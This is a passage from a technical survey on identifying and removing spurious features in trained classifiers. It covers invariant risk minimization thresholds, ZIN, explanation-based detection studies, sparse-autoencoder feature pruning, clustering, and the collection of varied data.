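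A network trained on the pooled data would therefore be the same under both accounts, apart from chance, and so would its gradients, activations and ablation results. Any procedure that uses only the network and these data must label the same feature as spurious in both cases, and will be wrong in one. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such mixture of environments, another account produces the same data with a different set of core features.

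The environment labels resolve this example because they show which feature's link to the label changes across environments. They would not help if neither link changed.

Lin and colleagues also tested the argument on handwritten digits. In one dataset, the digit's shape is the core feature and its color is spurious, and in the other the roles are reversed. The training data follow the two accounts above, and in the test data the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

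| Method | Environment labels? | Shape is core | Color is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the core feature only | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Environment inference starts with an ordinary model, uses it to split the data into artificial environments, and then looks for features that are stable across them. The method assumes that the first model relies on the spurious feature. In both datasets, the first model relies mostly on color, which is the better predictor in training. The method therefore discards color in both, although its assumption holds only in the first, where color is spurious.

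### What additional information must provide

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, replaces environment labels with other information recorded for each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. It learns to divide the examples using this information and looks for the division in which the chosen features' link to the label varies most. It then penalizes features whose link to the label varies. Two conditions are necessary:

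1. Once we know the core features, the additional information says nothing more about the label.
2. For every spurious feature, some division based on the additional information changes its link to the label.

The first condition rules out dividing the data by label, which would make even a core feature look unstable. The second condition restates the earlier limit, since a confounder that is equally strong at every time and place remains hidden.

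ZIN helped when the additional information was suitable. In one test, models had to recognize smiling in celebrity photographs, with gender as the spurious feature. Ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test environment. ZIN also reached 47.6% with one annotation other than gender, but it reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, including age, glasses and hair color. Invariant risk minimization, which received the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

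The choice of annotations needs care, though. One of the seven was high cheekbones, which a smile probably makes easier to see, so it may break the first condition. In a test on satellite data, models trained on other regions classified land cover in Africa with 66.1% accuracy when the annotation was location and 62.5% when it was climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the information that climate carries about land cover.

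### How many environments are enough

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a method of the same name that uses environment labels to rule out shortcuts. The paper proves that the method rules out every shortcut in linear models, but the proof requires the number of environments to grow with the number of parameters in the representation. In the paper's experiments, two environments were often enough.

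Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an exact threshold for a simple model. Each environment has unlimited data, the input is a linear mixture of core and spurious features, and all features follow bell curves around values that depend on the label. For spurious features, these values also depend on the environment. (Rosenfeld and colleagues call them "environmental" instead, because a feature that the label causes is not spurious in the strict sense.) If there are $d_e$ spurious features and $E$ environments, invariant risk minimization finds the correct predictor only if

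$$E > d_e.$$

With fewer environments, some combination of spurious features can look stable even though each feature varies. Suppose the label is $+1$ or $-1$, and two background features average 1 and 3 times the label in the first environment, and 3 and 1 times the label in the second. Their sum averages 4 times the label in both. If the noise is also equal, the best way to predict the label from the sum is the same in both environments, so comparing them cannot show that the sum is spurious. Adding a third environment in which both features average 1 times the label would show this, because the sum would average only 2 times the label there.

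Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor using such a combination alongside the core features has a lower training loss than the correct predictor. The method therefore selects the shortcut even when its optimization succeeds.

In this model, the two environments that Hu and colleagues used are enough for only one spurious feature. Having too few environments is probably a bigger problem for their variance penalty than for the gradient comparison, because the penalty pushes the network toward the combination of spurious features that stays stable across environments. An ordinarily trained module is unlikely to output exactly that combination.

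The result is worse for nonlinear networks, where Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only core features on nearly all training inputs but switches to the shortcut on inputs unlike those in training. Its penalty is low, yet if the spurious correlations reverse in a sufficiently different environment, the predictor's accuracy there is close to zero. The construction doesn't show that training would find such a predictor, but a low penalty can't rule one out.

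### More favorable results

Later work found that the threshold depends on the method and on how the environments differ. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, assume that the spread of the spurious features, and the correlations among them, also vary randomly between environments. In each round, their algorithm takes a new group of environments and keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose spread, given the label, is the same throughout the group. A spurious combination whose spread matches by chance in one group will probably not match in the next.

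The number of environments needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features, so doubling the features adds a roughly fixed number of environments. Under the same assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary training and invariant risk minimization can fail when there are no more environments than spurious features. However, the algorithm must be given the number of core features in advance, and the proof assumes unlimited data in each environment.

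More environments don't help if the method itself is flawed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines a case with two binary features, similar to the one in Lin and colleagues' argument. Two environments contain enough information to identify the core feature, but a practical version of invariant risk minimization still fails.

In other cases, adding one more environment can rule out the wrong features. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) includes a simulation with two features and 200 examples per environment. Two choices of features looked stable across the first two environments, but only one still did after a third was added. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) proves that differences between environments can identify the core features if spurious features never exactly make up for a missing core feature. The background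 features that add up to a stable sum show why such assumptions are necessary.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that the diversity of the environments matters more than their number. They measure diversity by $\gamma$, the largest shift in a spurious feature's average between environments, given the core features. For a linear model with $d$ features, $k$ of them core, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

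$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed in each, so the total stays the same. Doubling the shift cuts the total to a quarter. If the environments do not differ at all in how the spurious features depend on the label, no amount of data is enough.

The formula applies only if the environments vary in every spurious direction, which in this model requires at least $d-k+1$ environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold, so diversity doesn't remove the need for many environments in general. But fewer can be enough when the problem has a simpler structure. Zhou and colleagues' simulations had 4 core and 16 spurious features and, by default, four environments. The method had to pick the core features from these 20, without considering combinations. Raising the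 diversity from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share it got right from 20%, the rate expected from guessing, to 100%.

Their results on photographs are weaker evidence. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with invariant risk minimization rose from 74% to 86% when they moved from "low" to "high" diversity. But the high-diversity version also removed the correlation shared by the environments, and ordinary training improved even more, from 68% to 84%, so much of the gain must come from a weaker shortcut rather than better detection of it.

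Even with enough data, the search may be impractical. Zhou and colleagues prove that exhaustive search can identify some core features that no efficient algorithm can, assuming that a related problem is computationally hard. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

### Looking for an unknown signal in explanations

A person inspecting a network can use knowledge that isn't in the data. For example, someone who saw a heatmap centered on a hospital tag would know that something was wrong. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether inspection works when the person doesn't know what to look for.

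They used hand X-rays labeled by bone age, knee X-rays labeled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To create shortcuts, they gave the training images of a single class one of three signals: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then added the signal to new images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the signal, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every combination of class and signal.

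They compared explanations from these models in three ways:

- **Known-signal detection:** how closely the spurious model's explanation of an image with the signal matches the correct one, which highlights only the signal.
- **Cause for concern:** how similar the spurious and normal models' explanations are for images without the signal. A high value means that a person who sees only such images gets no warning.
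- **False alarm:** how similar the two models' explanations are for images with the signal. A high value means that the normal model also appears to rely on it.

The first type of explanation was feature attribution, which uses gradients to score each pixel. The table gives the average similarity for bone-age models. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass.

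| | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

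Attribution highlighted the tag when the test image contained it but largely missed the blur. It also highlighted the tag even in models that didn't use it. For dog breeds, the similarity between a normal model's explanation and one that highlights only the tag was 0.73 to 0.81. A heatmap centered on a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag.

The claim that attribution gives no warning on clean images is harder to judge from these numbers. The two models' heatmaps did differ, since their similarity was weak by the paper's own scale for every method except guided backpropagation. But two normal models from different training runs might differ just as much, and comparing their heatmaps would show whether the difference is a warning sign.

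The second type was concept activation. The user collects images that show a concept, such as the wrist or a hospital tag, and fits a linear classifier to find the direction in a layer's activations that represents it. The score measures how sensitive the model's prediction of a class is to that direction. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for each spurious signal, the method detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It was also less prone to false alarms. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores for spurious and normal models did not differ significantly.

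The third type ranks training images by their influence on the loss for a test image. When the test image contained the signal, more of the spurious model's top-ranked training images contained it too. But somebody would have to choose such a test image and notice what the top-ranked images had in common. A common quality check measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class. Spurious models scored better on this check, so it could give false confidence.

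### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
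|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper concludes that only concept activation led participants to reject the spurious model conclusively, and only when they were given a warning.

The explanations did have some effect. Without a warning, the median rating for the spurious model fell from 4 to 3 with each type of explanation, and the paper reports these results as statistically significant. With influential images, the normal model's median rating was also 3, so those participants may simply have become more cautious. With the other two types, participants rated the normal model higher than the spurious one. They seem to have noticed a problem but not been sure enough to reject the model.

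### Information that people cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) argues that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for known-signal detection, close to the perfect score of 1. The scores also can't be used to compare different types of explanation, because each type needs its own similarity measure.

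The researchers replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each artificial signal (a square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious models and 100 clean ones to recognize simple shapes. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart using explanations from 70 of each, then tested it on the other 30 of each. The table shows its accuracy in percent on two image collections, dSprites and 3dshapes. Guessing would give 50%.

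| Explanation | dSprites, square | dSprites, stripe | dSprites, noise | 3dshapes, square | 3dshapes, stripe | 3dshapes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 79.9 | 83.1 | 71.7 | 100 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| Influential images | 88.7 | 88.1 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 86.7 | 70.3 |
| Concepts | 71.5 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 59.5 | 72.0 | 56.9 |

The classifier often succeeded even on images that contained no signal and belonged to unrelated classes. For heatmaps on 3dshapes, its accuracy on such images was at least 98.4%, although a person would see nothing unusual in them. Learning a shortcut for one class apparently changes how a network processes other classes.

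This shows that explanations contain information about shortcuts, but not that anyone could use that information to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier learned from 70 models with the same signal it later had to detect. In practice, people who could train those models would already know the signal. Training the classifier on models with a square and testing it on models with a stripe would be more informative. If it still worked, it might be detecting shortcuts in general.

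Adebayo and colleagues' "cause for concern" measure rests on a strict assumption in the other direction, that the person sees only images without the signal. A reviewer who looks at enough real X-rays will probably come across a tag, but a blurred background or a scanner's noise pattern is easier to overlook, even when it appears in every image.

### Judging features by their meaning

Instead of asking people to judge a whole model, one can ask them to judge its features one at a time. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) does this for a language-model classifier, using features from sparse autoencoders. The method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

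1. Train the classifier on the available data.
2. Find the autoencoder features that affect its output.
3. Have a person inspect these features and set those irrelevant to the task to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier without them.

The test used short biographies labeled by profession. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so nothing in the data showed whether the classifier should predict profession or gender. The relevant part of the model contained 67 features. According to the paper, removing the ones a person judged irrelevant eliminated nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender, and most of the improvement came from step 3.

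Two later papers report similar results on the same biographies. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeats the procedure with autoencoders specialized for the subject and reports a further improvement, again mostly from removing features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) finds the features with a sparse linear method and tests three language models. After a person marked the gender features, classifiers predicted gender with close to 50% accuracy, which is about chance, and accuracy on professions was comparable to SHIFT's.

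The earlier impossibility argument doesn't apply to this method because a person supplies the knowledge that being a woman is not part of being a nurse, which the data can't provide. The method also relies on the autoencoder having separate features for gender. As earlier examples showed, autoencoders can mix correlated features, and here the correlation is perfect.

Gender is an easy test because features that respond to "she" or "her" are simple to recognize. The researchers also chose the dataset for its gender correlation, so the people judging the features probably knew what to expect. Adebayo and colleagues found that knowing about the confounder in advance can change the result. A fairer test would use judges who know the task but haven't been told about the confounder.

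In a network with several tasks, the person has to judge each feature separately for each task and remove it only from the input of the predictors that shouldn't use it.

### Clustering images without labels

Inspecting every feature takes time, and clustering can narrow the search. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) looks for dimensions of an image model that predict the label. According to *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025), the method then generates images that differ in only one such dimension, and a person decides whether the attribute that changes is core or spurious.

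Kuhn and colleagues use existing images instead. Their procedure for a vision transformer, which divides each image into patches, is:

1. Average the last block's activations over all patches of each held-out image, and reduce the result to 50 numbers.
2. Divide the images into two clusters.
3. Take the 20 images closest to the center of each cluster, and find the patches that differ most from those in the other cluster.
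4. Have a language model describe these patches and summarize what they have in common.
5. Have an expert read the summaries and decide whether either cluster reflects a shortcut.

Kuhn and colleagues then remove similar patches from new images and retrain the last layer. They report large gains in worst-group accuracy and better results than methods that use group labels. One test used skin images with colored patches. They had to paste patches onto malignant images to create the worst group, so the earlier concern about pasted patches applies here too.

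The expert is optional, because a formula can also choose the cluster:

$$\text{score} = h + e^{-b_{\text{dom}}} + \left(1 - e^{-b_{\text{other}}}\right).$$

$h$ is high when most images in the cluster belong to one class. The other two terms use the Brier score $b$, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, for the cluster's dominant class and for the other class. The cluster's overall score is highest when the network is confidently right about the dominant class and confidently wrong about the other class.

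Suppose 95 images in a cluster are benign and 5 are malignant, and the network gives all of them a 99% probability of being benign. The Brier score for the malignant images is 0.98, so the last term is 0.62. If the network instead gave the malignant images a 90% probability of being malignant, their Brier score and the last term would both be 0.01. The exceptions therefore distinguish a shortcut from a core feature that predicts the class well.

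This term is also the formula's weak point, because it measures nothing if the confounder has no exceptions in the held-out data. Mislabeled images can also look like confident mistakes even when the network relies on the core feature. The formula always chooses the cluster with the higher score, so it will label a cluster as the shortcut even if the network has none. Kuhn and colleagues report that people's judgments overwhelmingly agreed with the formula, but their tests used datasets with known shortcuts.

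One could apply the method to separate modules by clustering each module's output and comparing the descriptions of the clusters. A module whose clusters differ by background would be a candidate for the gradient and ablation tests. A shortcut that affects every image a little, such as a scanner's noise pattern, may not form a cluster or have a patch that anyone could describe.

### Collecting data that vary on purpose

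New data can break a correlation that no analysis of the old data could expose. The new data should differ from the old in something that might produce the correlation, such as the hospital, scanner, season or region. Choosing what to vary requires some knowledge of how the data arose, but not the identity of the confounder. For example, if a second hospital uses tags differently, its X-rays might reveal that the network relies on tags, even if nobody had thought of them.

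Zhou and colleagues suggest a quick check of whether the environments differ enough. For each feature in the network's penultimate layer, they calculate the correlation with the label in every environment and subtract the lowest value from the highest. The median difference across features was 0.22 in their Waterbirds setting with a strong background bias and 0.42 in the one with a weak bias. If the median is low, they recommend finding more varied environments before collecting more examples from similar ones.

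A high median is less reassuring, because one important feature may still have the same correlation everywhere. That feature could be either a core feature or an undetected shortcut.

Possible confounders are easier to find in networks with several tasks, because each task's labels mark possible spurious features for the others. To look for a label-label confounder, one can collect examples that break the usual pairing of labels, such as cows indoors or scarves without hats. This doesn't require knowing whether the region, the season or something else caused the pairing. With 18 tasks, as in MovieLens, there are 153 pairs to check, and it makes sense to start with the most strongly correlated ones.

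Someone still has to decide whether one task's features are core for another. A film's "children's" label may legitimately change the rating expected for it as an animated film. Breaking the label pairs also doesn't address confounders that none of the tasks label, such as the camera. For those, people need to vary how they collect the data.
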